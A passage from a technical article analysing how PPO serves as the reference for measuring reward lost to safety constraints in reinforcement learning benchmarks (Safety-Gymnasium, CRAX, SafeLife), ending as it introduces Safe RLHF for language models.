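The losses vary far more in navigation tasks. With the car-like robot, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.43 on the easier Goal task and 0.01 on the easier Button task. The following table gives some of the raw results that Ji and colleagues report (for the first row, these imply a slightly higher ratio of 0.45):

| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
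|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal, Level 1 | 32.6 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Car, Goal, Level 2 | 31.6 | 215.7 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Car, Button, Level 1 | 15.7 | 398.8 | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| Ant, Goal, Level 1 | 82.0 | 45.3 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| Ant, Goal, Level 2 | 86.1 | 165.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

At Level 1, the Goal task has a cost only for entering hazards. It also contains a vase, which carries no cost. Button is more demanding because, according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the robot also incurs a cost for touching any of four moving gremlins or pressing a wrong button. Reducing the car's cost from PPO's level to 25 requires a 58% cut on Goal and a 94% cut on Button.

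The two levels of the Goal task show the effect of extra obstacles more directly, since the robot and the goal are the same. With the car, PPO's return barely changed between levels because PPO can ignore the cost of the obstacles, while PPO-Lagrangian's return was 96% lower on the level with more obstacles.

Longer routes alone are unlikely to cause such a large drop. More plausibly, a clumsy agent early in training hits something on almost any route to the goal. The multiplier then rises until staying put scores better than heading for the goal, and an agent that stays put gets no experience of safe routes. The Level 2 results fit this explanation, since the ant earned almost no reward and used none of its cost allowance.

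On the car's easier Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian could have avoided at least part of its loss in reward. It stayed below half the safety limit, while RCPO, another method with a Lagrange multiplier, earned a reward of 18.5 within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 27.5 and exceeded the limit by only 2.3. On the Button task, none of the eight methods kept more than 8% of PPO's reward, and only PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version met the limit. We can't tell from these results whether a good safe policy exists that every method missed.

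The last reductions in cost also tend to lose the most return per unit of cost avoided. For the invented robot from earlier, switching from the direct route to the detour loses 0.08 units of return per unit of cost avoided, while switching from the detour to standing still loses 2.6. Tomilin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased reward.

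### Rankings in CRAX

CRAX is a larger comparison, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven other methods for 500 million steps per run, with ten seeds for each of the 24 combinations of task and level. They scored the final policies over 128 episodes and called a method safe if its average cost was below 25. The winner for each combination was the safe method with the highest reward.

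The last column below adds a more lenient count, calculated from their detailed results, which includes costs up to 10% over the limit.

| Method | Wins | Safe, out of 24 | Cost at most 27.5, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 3 (12%) | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 1 | 12 (50%) | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 (96%) | 24 |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 19 (79%) | 24 |
| Sauté PPO | 1 | 6 (25%) | 6 |
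| P3O | 8 | 17 (71%) | 22 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 (83%) | 23 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 (58%) | 21 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe most often, and P3O won most often. P3O was safe much less often than PPO-Lagrangian under the strict cutoff, but its violations were small. Its highest average cost was 29.0, whereas PPO's violations ranged from 36.7 to 1,245. An agent that uses its full cost allowance will sometimes go slightly over the limit, and the strict cutoff counts that the same as PPO's worst result. Under the lenient count, the differences in safety between PPO-Lagrangian, PID control, P3O and FOCOPS mostly disappear.

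A method could also win without solving the task or earning the most reward. At the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot should walk with four of its feet off the ground, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 against 0.0 for the other safe methods, but none of them solved the task. At the hardest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned more reward than P3O (63.6 against 56.0) but lost because its cost was 26.6.

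Sauté's poor results are probably due largely to one setting, the discount factor for its cost budget. CRAX set it to 0.99 instead of the original 1. With a value below 1, the remaining budget grows at every step that incurs no cost, which can allow more total cost later. When Tomilin and colleagues tried 0.95 on three tasks, costs rose to between 84 and 102. At 0.999, costs fell below 12, but two of the three agents earned negative reward.

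At the easiest level of Point Goal, CRPO gave up little reward to reduce cost. In the recorded episode described earlier, it avoided most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, compared with PPO's 33. Averaged over ten seeds, CRPO earned 9% less reward than PPO and incurred 75% less cost.

On Point Circle, the price rose with the level:

| Level | PPO reward | Best safe reward | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
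| 1 | 127.0 | 114.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 127.2 | 88.4 | 69% |
| 3 | 127.5 | 57.7 | 45% |

Much of this loss is probably unavoidable. The robot earns the most reward by circling at a fixed radius, but the permitted area shrinks at each level, and the harder levels add hazards inside it. PPO ignores the boundary and earns the same reward at every level. In a recorded episode at Level 3, CRPO circled more tightly, stayed inside the boundary, and briefly touched one hazard.

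On the hardest block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 5.8 with a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS earned 40.8 with a cost of 24.3. Both met the same cost limit, so the limit does not explain PPO-Lagrangian's low reward.

### Safety during training

All these scores are for agents at the end of training. An agent that learns on a physical robot can do damage long before then, and a method that produces a good final policy may have been very unsafe during training.

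Tomilin and colleagues therefore also measured the average cost above the limit over the whole of training, for four constrained methods on the Level 1 tasks. P3O learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version on five of the eight tasks, but it also had the largest violations on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Point Circle. On the task where a humanoid must stay below a speed limit, P3O's excess averaged more than 25 per episode, so its average cost was more than double the limit. Episodes on this task last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes, and an excess of 25 in each would total over six million. The final policy's cost on this task was 19.3, which doesn't reflect the violations during training.

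PPO-Lagrangian and PID control also exceeded the limit during training on the humanoid task but met it at the end. FOCOPS never exceeded it, but it barely learned to move, finishing with a reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

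P3O looks safer in OmniSafe's case study than in the CRAX experiment. In OmniSafe, its cost fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's and exceeded the limit less often, though its reward was slightly lower. The two experiments used different tasks, but the penalty weight κ may also matter. The CRAX version starts κ at 0.01 and raises it by 10% at a time, so it needs 49 increases to reach 1, and the agent is close to unconstrained early in training. A larger starting weight would probably be safer, though it might also slow learning.

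The evidence on PID control is more consistent. In CRAX, PID control violated the limit less than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either violated it. Ji and colleagues found that it earned similar rewards to PPO-Lagrangian during training and spent less time in what they call the "strongly unsafe" range. They also found that PPO-Lagrangian was more often strongly unsafe than CPO, and more often strongly safe. This fits the cycles of overshoot and excessive caution that a lagging multiplier produces, which an average over training can hide.

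### Starting from a PPO policy

Many constrained agents get stuck before they learn the task, so Tomilin and colleagues tested whether it would help to teach the task first and safety afterwards. On four tasks at the hardest level, they trained PPO on reward alone for half of the steps, then used its network weights to initialize a constrained method, which they trained for the other half.

| Task | PPO's final cost after a full run | Effect of starting from PPO |
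|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | 36.7 | Improved performance |
| Humanoid Height | 53.8 | No benefit |
| Reacher Reach | 105.6 | Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit |
| Point Goal | 192.7 | No benefit |

On Walker Pathway, agents trained with the constraint from the start were overcautious and left much of their allowance unused. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, earned a reward of 2,076 with a cost of 14.8, compared with PPO's reward of 11,025. Agents that started from PPO made better use of the allowance.

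PPO's cost was closest to the limit on this task, which may be why the approach worked there. A walker that already nearly meets the limit needs only small corrections to its steps. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to reach a target without crossing hazards, PPO's cost was over four times the limit, so much of what it had learned was probably unsafe and had to change. But four tasks are too few to establish this pattern.

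Tomilin and colleagues also tried a curriculum in which agents spent a third of their training steps on each level, from easiest to hardest. It improved performance on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, and on Reacher Reach for every method except PID control. Neither the curriculum nor starting from PPO helped on Point Goal. A curriculum also keeps the constraint in place throughout training, while the PPO stage does nothing to limit cost. Starting from PPO therefore makes sense only if that stage runs in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm.

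### FormulaOne: low cost without progress

Safety-Gymnasium also includes a racing task, FormulaOne, in which a car has to reach seven goals in order around a walled track. Level 0 has no barriers and no cost. Levels 1 and 2 each have 200 barriers, and Level 2 places more of them near the goals. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used this task to test whether an image-recognition model could help PPO-Lagrangian avoid collisions. They also trained standard methods for comparison, for one million steps with a limit of 25. These are average costs at or near the end of training:

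| Method | Level 1 cost | Level 2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 217.0 | 269.2 |
| P3O | 133.0 | 58.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 10 passes per batch | 67.9 | 55.8 |
| CUP | 46.9 | 33.0 |
| FOCOPS | 45.1 | 27.6 |
| CPO | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| PPO with PID control | not tested | 22.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 40 passes per batch | not tested | 20.9 |

Every constrained method had a much lower cost than PPO on Level 2, but most still exceeded the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's results varied widely between two configurations. When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the final policies on Level 2, the average cost was 10.7 with 40 passes and 108.6 with 10. The configurations also differed in their initial multiplier and random seeds, and one had only two runs and the other three, so the number of passes may not explain the difference.

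To check how far the cars got, Tetteh and Fleming then ran 1,000 Level 2 episodes with policies from six methods, including PPO, CPO and the 10-pass version of PPO-Lagrangian. No car reached the first of the seven goals. PPO's cars travelled furthest and had the highest cost, and the correlation between average distance and average cost across the six methods was 0.98. They conclude that lower cost largely reflected less movement.

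Less movement does not fully explain CPO's lower cost. CPO's cars travelled 39% as far as PPO's but incurred 11% of the cost, so they also incurred less cost per unit of distance. This does not show that they steered better. A car incurs cost on every step it touches a barrier, and PPO's cars were touching one for about a third of each episode. A few long periods stuck against a barrier could account for much of the difference.

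A milder form of the same problem can arise when agents do make progress. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, adding the image-based signals to PPO-Lagrangian reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic. But 28.6% of episodes with the added signals combined zero cost with very little reward, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore have come from agents driving less.

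An agent can earn more reward than the others without learning the task. PPO's average return in the FormulaOne evaluation was 1.45, the highest of the six methods, but reaching a single goal earns a bonus of 10. Its return was only 1.6 on Level 0, which has no barriers, so it had not learned the task even there. If returns were normalized by PPO's, CPO would score 0.08, which would suggest that safety reduced performance by 92%, even though neither agent could drive the track.

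## When the PPO reference misleads

If a constrained agent gets a higher return than PPO, then PPO has not found the best policy available to it. The gap between their returns is then a poor measure of how much return is lost to the safety constraint. PPO may fall short because its update rule suits the task badly, because its code or settings limit its performance, or because a few unlucky runs lower its average.

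### Constrained agents that earned more than PPO

Ji and colleagues compared PPO with eight constrained methods on 20 Level 1 navigation tasks. The constrained agent had the higher return in 19 of the 160 comparisons. The largest ratio was on PointPush1, where the Point robot pushes a box to a goal. There, RCPO, one of the methods with a Lagrange multiplier, had 5.30 times PPO's return. RCPO also had 1.70 times PPO's return on CarCircle1, where the car-like robot circles near a boundary it must not cross.

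On PointPush1, PPO's return was 0.82 and RCPO's was 4.35. Both used networks of the same size, so PPO could in principle have learned RCPO's policy, and its return was at least 3.5 below the best possible. RCPO also met the cost limit of 25, with a cost of 23.5, while PPO's cost was 57.8. Since RCPO's return was about five times PPO's, the ratio of the two doesn't measure how much return is lost by satisfying the safety constraint.

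RCPO's result on CarCircle1 is less useful because its cost of 77.8 was three times the limit, so it doesn't show what a safe agent could earn there. It still shows that PPO was far from the optimum, since PPO had both a lower return (21.9 against 37.8) and a higher cost (208.7). Only five of the 19 agents that beat PPO met the cost limit.

These scores come from ten evaluation rounds and a small number of seeds, so chance could strongly affect any single ratio. But five of the eight constrained methods beat PPO on PointPush1, so a chance high score by one method is unlikely to be the explanation.

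The update rule is a better explanation. Four of the eight methods use second-order updates like TRPO's: TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO and PCPO, a projection-based relative of CPO. These four account for 15 of the 19 cases. PPO-Lagrangian, the method closest to PPO, never beat it on these tasks. RCPO builds on natural policy gradient, so its proper control would be an unconstrained natural policy gradient agent. Unconstrained TRPO also averaged 1.44 times PPO's return on the six Point tasks that Ray and colleagues used, which is direct evidence that PPO can lose to another algorithm even without constraints.

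### How one ratio changes an average

A ratio of 5.30 has a large effect on an average in which most scores lie between 0 and 1. The following table uses the normalised returns on the 20 navigation tasks and ignores cost:

| Method | Mean, all 20 tasks | Mean without PointPush1 | Median, all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

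Leaving out PointPush1 reverses the order of the three methods and moves RCPO from first to last. Ranking by the median gives the same order as leaving the task out.

RCPO did well on PointPush1, and an average should reflect that. But how much the result raises the average depends on how little PPO earned, as with the ant's box-pushing scores discussed earlier.

Dividing by PPO's return can't change how the methods rank on a single task, because every method's return is divided by the same positive number. It changes only how much each task counts in the average.

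### Could the constraint have helped?

Someone might reply that PPO was trained well and that the constraint helped the other agents explore. The cost signal provides information about collisions, so an agent penalized for each one might learn to steer sooner than an agent whose only signal is a lack of progress.

CRAX has a possible example. At the second level of Point Goal, PPO earned a reward of 30.0 with a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. P3O also earned more than twice PPO's reward while staying under the cost limit, and both methods had a similar lead at the third level. At the first level, PPO and FOCOPS earned about the same reward. The robot can drive through every hazard at the first level, but the other two levels add solid obstacles. Learning to avoid these would help the robot reach its goals, and only the constrained agents receive a cost for touching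 them.

Other results from the same task don't fit this explanation. Sauté PPO also earned about twice PPO's reward at both levels, but its costs were 127 and 191, so it does not seem to have learned to avoid hazards in general. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID control and CRPO received the same cost signal and earned less than PPO. If constraints generally helped exploration, PPO-Lagrangian should also have benefited in Safety-Gymnasium, but its best normalised return on the 20 navigation tasks was 0.98.

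At the easiest level of Walker Pathway, PPO-Lagrangian earned 9% more reward than PPO, and P3O earned 11% more. Falling over incurs a cost on this task, which may have taught the walker to stay upright. However, these differences could be noise, because Tomilin and colleagues put the typical uncertainty for the task at around 30% with ten seeds.

The question is not settled, but PPO is a poor reference here either way, because it could have learned the better policy and did not.

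A direct test would be to remove the constraint and continue training the constrained agent's network on reward alone. The return it reached would be a better reference than the original PPO run.

### Five programs called PPO

PPO's score also depends on the implementation. Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to code details such as reward scaling. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether different PPO implementations give the same results, and found 23 papers that assumed implementations of the same algorithm were interchangeable.

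Hundal and colleagues trained PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Half of the runs with OpenAI's original Baselines code, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. The researchers suspect serious bugs in RLlib and Tianshou, but they concentrated on explaining the smaller differences among the other three libraries.

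Those three programs were about equal overall but differed significantly on nine games. On Atlantis, for example, Baselines scored about 2.1 million and the other two about 0.9 million, because a default setting outside the algorithm gave Baselines longer episodes. Once all three programs had the same episode limit, Baselines scored 0.85 million, and the differences on Atlantis and two other games were no longer significant.

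Six games still differed, and the researchers could not explain why, even after testing two other discrepancies in how the programs clip and average gradients. With 56 tests at the 5% level, two or three significant results would be expected by chance, so a few of the nine may not be real. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap in Chopper Command, where Baselines scored about 900 even with the corrected limit, while the others scored 5,500 and 6,100.

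Hundal and colleagues then repeated an older study of the best settings for DDPG, using a different DDPG implementation. Two of the three conclusions they tested changed. The original study had found that one network size was better than two others, but in the new implementation a smaller network did equally well. The original had also found that leaving rewards unscaled was best, but reward scaling now made no clear difference.

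Atari games have no safety costs, but Ji and colleagues' results show a similar problem in safe reinforcement learning. They compared their PPO-Lagrangian code with OpenAI's on ten tasks. On the humanoid speed task, their code achieved a normalised return of 0.72, against 0.07 for OpenAI's. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's code did better, earning 0.66 within the cost limit, while Ji and colleagues' code earned 0.47 and exceeded the limit by half. A researcher who takes PPO from one library and a constrained method from another could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of the constraint.

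Even the PPO that set Safety Gym's scale was a particular variant. Ray and colleagues used early stopping, which ends an update once the policy has moved too far, in place of other regularisers common in PPO programs. One common regulariser is an entropy bonus. When Tomilin and colleagues removed it from PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, reward fell from 25.3 to 4.7. Their code and tasks differed from Safety Gym's, so this does not show that Safety Gym's PPO was weak, but a more conventional PPO might have set a different scale.

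### Batch size and the choice of reference

*Safety First*, a student project by Bradie, Haas and colleagues at Carleton College, found that batch size could decide which unconstrained algorithm looked better. On the harder Goal task for the car, PPO's return was about 25 and TRPO's about 18 when the policy was updated every 1,024 steps. With updates every 20,000 steps and almost the same total data, TRPO overtook PPO.

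Their humanoid experiment shows a more serious consequence. With the small batches, unconstrained TRPO stayed within the cost limit of 25, while PPO's cost averaged about 800. TRPO had not learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit, so a researcher who had used only TRPO would have wrongly concluded that the limit did not restrict the robot. With larger batches, TRPO performed much like PPO and its cost rose too. Many of these runs used a single seed, so the exact scores are weak evidence, but the same mistake is a real risk with any poorly trained reference.

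### Did the ranking measure constraint handling or tuning?

Tomilin and colleagues took their default settings from Brax, a simulation library whose developers had tuned them for robots that move without constraints. To see how much this mattered, they varied one setting at a time on three tasks, training each version for 300 million steps with three seeds. The largest effect came from PPO's clip range, ε, and it was not confined to the Point Push results given earlier. The table shows reward at ε = 0.3, the default, and then at ε = 0.1:

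| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 → 37.2 | 25.3 → 81.2 | 38.0 → 108.7 |
| PPO with PID control | 34.0 → 37.3 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 48.8 → 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.3 → 37.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 28.9 → 116.4 |
| FOCOPS (does not use ε) | 36.8 | 50.3 | 112.9 |

At the default ε, FOCOPS earned the most reward on all three tasks. At ε = 0.1, all three PPO-based methods earned more than FOCOPS on Point Goal and Point Push, and P3O also did so on Reacher Reach. Costs stayed close to the limit in most of these runs, so the PPO-based methods did not gain their extra reward by becoming much less safe. P3O's cost on Reacher Reach fell from 32.2 to 22.1.

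The entropy bonus, another setting shared by the methods, can also reverse the ranking. With no bonus, FOCOPS earned 53.5 on Point Push and the other three earned less than 10. With a bonus four times the default, FOCOPS earned 29.3 and the others earned 70 to 75.

So the Point Push ranking at the default settings mostly measured how well those settings suited each method. Changing the parts that handle cost had less effect. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's reward ranged only from 23.7 to 39.4 across three learning rates for its multiplier. A weaker KL penalty raised FOCOPS's reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in a longer run, which is still below 81 but removes much of the gap.

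The sweep left out unconstrained PPO, so the reference is PPO at the default settings, which earned 64.5 on Point Push after 500 million steps. Compared with this, PPO-Lagrangian's reward is 61% lower at ε = 0.3 and 26% higher at ε = 0.1. Unconstrained PPO would probably improve at ε = 0.1 too, since the change seems to help the robot learn to push. Until someone runs that experiment, neither figure is a good estimate of how much the cost limit reduces reward.

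### Random seeds

In Tomilin and colleagues' seed study, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Beyond five seeds, it narrowed only slowly. With ten, it extended about 5% either side of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle, and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

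Suppose an algorithm earns about 31 in three quarters of its runs and learns nothing in the rest, so its true average is about 23. The chance that three runs all succeed is 42%. If they score 30, 31 and 32, the usual 95% interval runs from 28.5 to 33.5 and excludes the true average. With ten runs, the chance that all succeed drops to 6%.

Errors in PPO's score and in the constrained agent's score both affect a normalised return. If each score is uncertain by 22% and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by roughly 31%.

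The CRAX results contain an accidental test of PPO's own reliability. In some tasks, the three levels differ mainly in what counts as unsafe. PPO takes no account of cost, so it should earn about the same reward at every level:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 | 203.6 | 206.2 |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 | 3,532 | 3,868 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 | 5,966 | 2,583 |

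PPO was consistent on the reaching task, but its reward on the humanoid speed task more than halved between Levels 2 and 3. PPO ignores the speed limit, so if that is the only difference between these levels, the drop must come from training noise, even though each figure averages ten seeds. The best safe agent at Level 3 earned 903, which is 35% of PPO's reward at that level but only 15% of its reward at Level 2.

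### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to print raw scores beside normalised ones, as Ji and colleagues do. A reader who sees that PPO earned 0.82 on PointPush1 will not take a ratio of 5.30 at face value. It is also easy to report a median as well as a mean.

Tuning PPO as thoroughly as its rivals takes more computing. Repeating CRAX's sweep of the shared settings for unconstrained PPO would take 99 runs (11 combinations of settings on three tasks, with three seeds each). At the speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for PPO on the reaching task, this would take about 13 hours on one GPU. Such checks would take much longer in older simulators. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their two-week evaluation would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers should also rerun the winning settings with new seeds, because the best of 11 three-run averages is likely to be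 partly luck.

An equal tuning budget is hard to define when methods have different numbers of settings. PID control has three gains to tune that plain PPO lacks. Giving each method the same number of trial runs is reasonable, though it favours methods with fewer settings. That may be fair, since users would have to tune those settings too.

A second unconstrained agent, such as TRPO or the slower SAC, helps reveal a weak PPO run. Researchers can also use the highest return that any agent, constrained or not, achieved on a task as the reference. This needs no extra training and prevents ratios above 1. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and every published ratio changes when someone trains a better agent.

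More seeds reduce the noise, but halving a confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. Five seeds seem a sensible minimum given Tomilin and colleagues' results, with more for tasks where some runs fail completely. It makes sense to give PPO more seeds than the other methods, because an error in its score affects every ratio on that task.

A PPO agent with a well-chosen fixed penalty on cost would show how much reward an agent can get within the cost limit, which plain PPO can't show however well it is trained. CRAX's fixed-penalty version uses a weight of 1 on every task. That weight was too small on the easiest level of Point Push, where the agent's cost was 151. It was probably too large on the easiest humanoid speed task, because the agent's cost was only 1 when the limit was 25.

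Tuning the penalty weight as thoroughly as Spoor and colleagues did takes a lot of compute, but a smaller search with five weights and five seeds would take 25 runs per task, which is practical for a few tasks in a fast simulator. A constrained method that earns less reward than the best fixed penalty at the same safety cost gives up more reward than the limit requires.

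## PPO as the reference for side effects and for language models

The robot benchmarks define unsafe steps in advance, and the simulator counts them. Other harms have no built-in count, because an agent can break things nobody listed and a chatbot can give a harmful answer that no simple rule detects. Researchers studying side effects and language models have also used agents trained on reward alone as a reference, but in language-model work that reference is often missing or already takes some account of harm.

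### How SafeLife scores damage

A side effect is damage that an agent does while pursuing its goal and that its reward does not account for. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built puzzles to study side effects, using the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked goal area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit.

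The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the agent's points. Many are fragile, so one careless move can make a whole pattern collapse or spread. The levels test whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody told it about, so Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty that singles out green cells.

The program scores the damage by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent:

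1. After an episode of t steps, it runs the level for about 1,000 more steps and records how often each cell is green.
2. It runs the same level from the start for t steps with no agent, then records the next 1,000 steps in the same way.
3. It calculates the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the least effort needed to turn one into the other by moving cells.

Moving a cell by one square adds 0.20 to the distance, moving it by five squares adds 0.76, and creating or destroying a cell adds 1. The program then divides this distance by the largest possible damage on that level. Averaging over 1,000 steps matters because some patterns oscillate or change at random, so a single snapshot could differ even if the agent had touched nothing.

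An agent that does nothing gets a perfect damage score of 0. The reward-only PPO agent shows how much damage to expect from an agent that does the task and ignores everything else.

### What a simple penalty achieves

Wainwright and Eckersley trained PPO agents on points alone, and others with a penalty λ for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level, whatever its colour. They tested each agent ten times on 100 fixed levels per task. Performance is the share of possible points, or for navigation the share of levels in which the agent reached the exit:

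| Task | Penalty λ | Performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Creating patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Creating patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Removing patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Removing patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Removing patterns | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Navigation | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Navigation | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

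The damage caused by the PPO agent fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agent stopped wandering and headed for its goals, but further training did not make it safer. Greater skill therefore prevents some accidental damage, but the agent still has no reason to walk around a green pattern on the shortest route.

The penalty helped when the surroundings were static. With λ = 1, agents creating patterns did 40% less damage than PPO and performed about 12% worse. The penalty failed on navigation levels, where patterns change by themselves, because the agent loses points for changes it did not cause.

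The penalty also produced a new side effect. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. On pattern-removal levels with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns from 0.09, about the score of an agent that leaves them alone, to 0.91. The agents were destroying new yellow cells to return the level to its starting state.

Another sweep, in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, combined performance and damage in one score:

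score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. On pattern creation with spawners, every agent in the sweep scored below 0. However, whether an agent scores below 0 depends on the formula's weights. Wainwright and Eckersley's reward-only agent scores about −15 on the same task, but it would score +12 if side effects had a weight of 100.

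The sweep's results for pattern removal do not depend on the weights in this way. Small penalties made little difference, but performance dropped sharply once λ reached about 0.35. Damage approached zero only after the agents had stopped attempting the task, and no intermediate penalty produced an agent that was both safe and useful.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve, instead of changes in the grid. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses one or more auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. With n of them, the agent trains on:

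R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the return the agent could expect under auxiliary reward i. If there is one auxiliary reward and destroying a pattern would lower the expected return under it from 5 to 3, then with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2. Pushing a crate that the agent can easily push back changes its future options very little, so the penalty is small. The designer does not need to list what the agent should protect.

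Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward. Their agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They spent the next million steps learning Q for this reward, then trained a PPO agent on R_AUP for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent was PPO trained on the task reward alone for all five million steps.

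They ran up to 18 training runs per task, each on a set of eight levels, and evaluated the agents on the levels they had trained on:

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creating patterns, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |

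They also tested a penalty on differences from the starting state, much like Wainwright and Eckersley's. Agents trained with it did less damage than AUP agents on pattern removal and on the levels with more green cells, but earned less reward. On levels with spawners, they usually earned none. AUP's advantage was therefore clearest on those levels, where the surroundings change by themselves.

Wainwright and Eckersley expected safety to reduce performance, but AUP earned more reward than PPO on two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues reply that safety may reduce the performance of the best possible policies even if it does not reduce that of trained ones, and suggest that the AUP penalty may have helped the agent learn. PPO was also a weak reference on the easy levels, where a deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy agent also trained on reward alone, eventually earned more than AUP.

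The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain too. In a separate sweep on the easy levels, the same default settings gave 98% of PPO's reward and just over half its side effects, compared with 28% of its side effects in the main experiment. The level sets differed, and Turner and colleagues note that AUP seems sensitive to them. It is more certain that AUP reduces side effects, because even its worst setting for the size of the compressed image did less damage than PPO, however many levels the agents trained on. Agents stopped moving when the final λ was well above 0.5, a familiar failure when the penalty is too large.

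SafeLife's damage score is reasonably trustworthy because no agent trains on it. Language-model researchers usually lack an exact measure of this kind.

### PPO in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For PPO, the language model is the policy, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is one complete answer.

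People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. During training, the reward model scores only finished answers, so every token before the last has a reward of zero. A value network predicts the final score from the unfinished text, which lets PPO estimate an advantage for each token and apply its usual clipped objective.

RLHF also subtracts a penalty at every token:

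β × log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. If the frozen copy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the current model gives it 0.6, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. On average, these penalties measure the KL divergence from the frozen copy. PPO's clipping compares the model only with the version that generated the latest batch, so clipping alone would let it drift far from the frozen copy over many updates.

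The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, whether or not that starting point is safe, so it can help preserve safety only if the model already has it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that KL-regularised training on mathematics or code left harmfulness almost unchanged, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased it. The paper attributes this to rewards that have little connection with unsafe text, so the result may not hold for a reward that favours complying with every request.

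### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the constrained approach to language models. In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge which answer is better overall, which forces them to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators label each answer safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm, then rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

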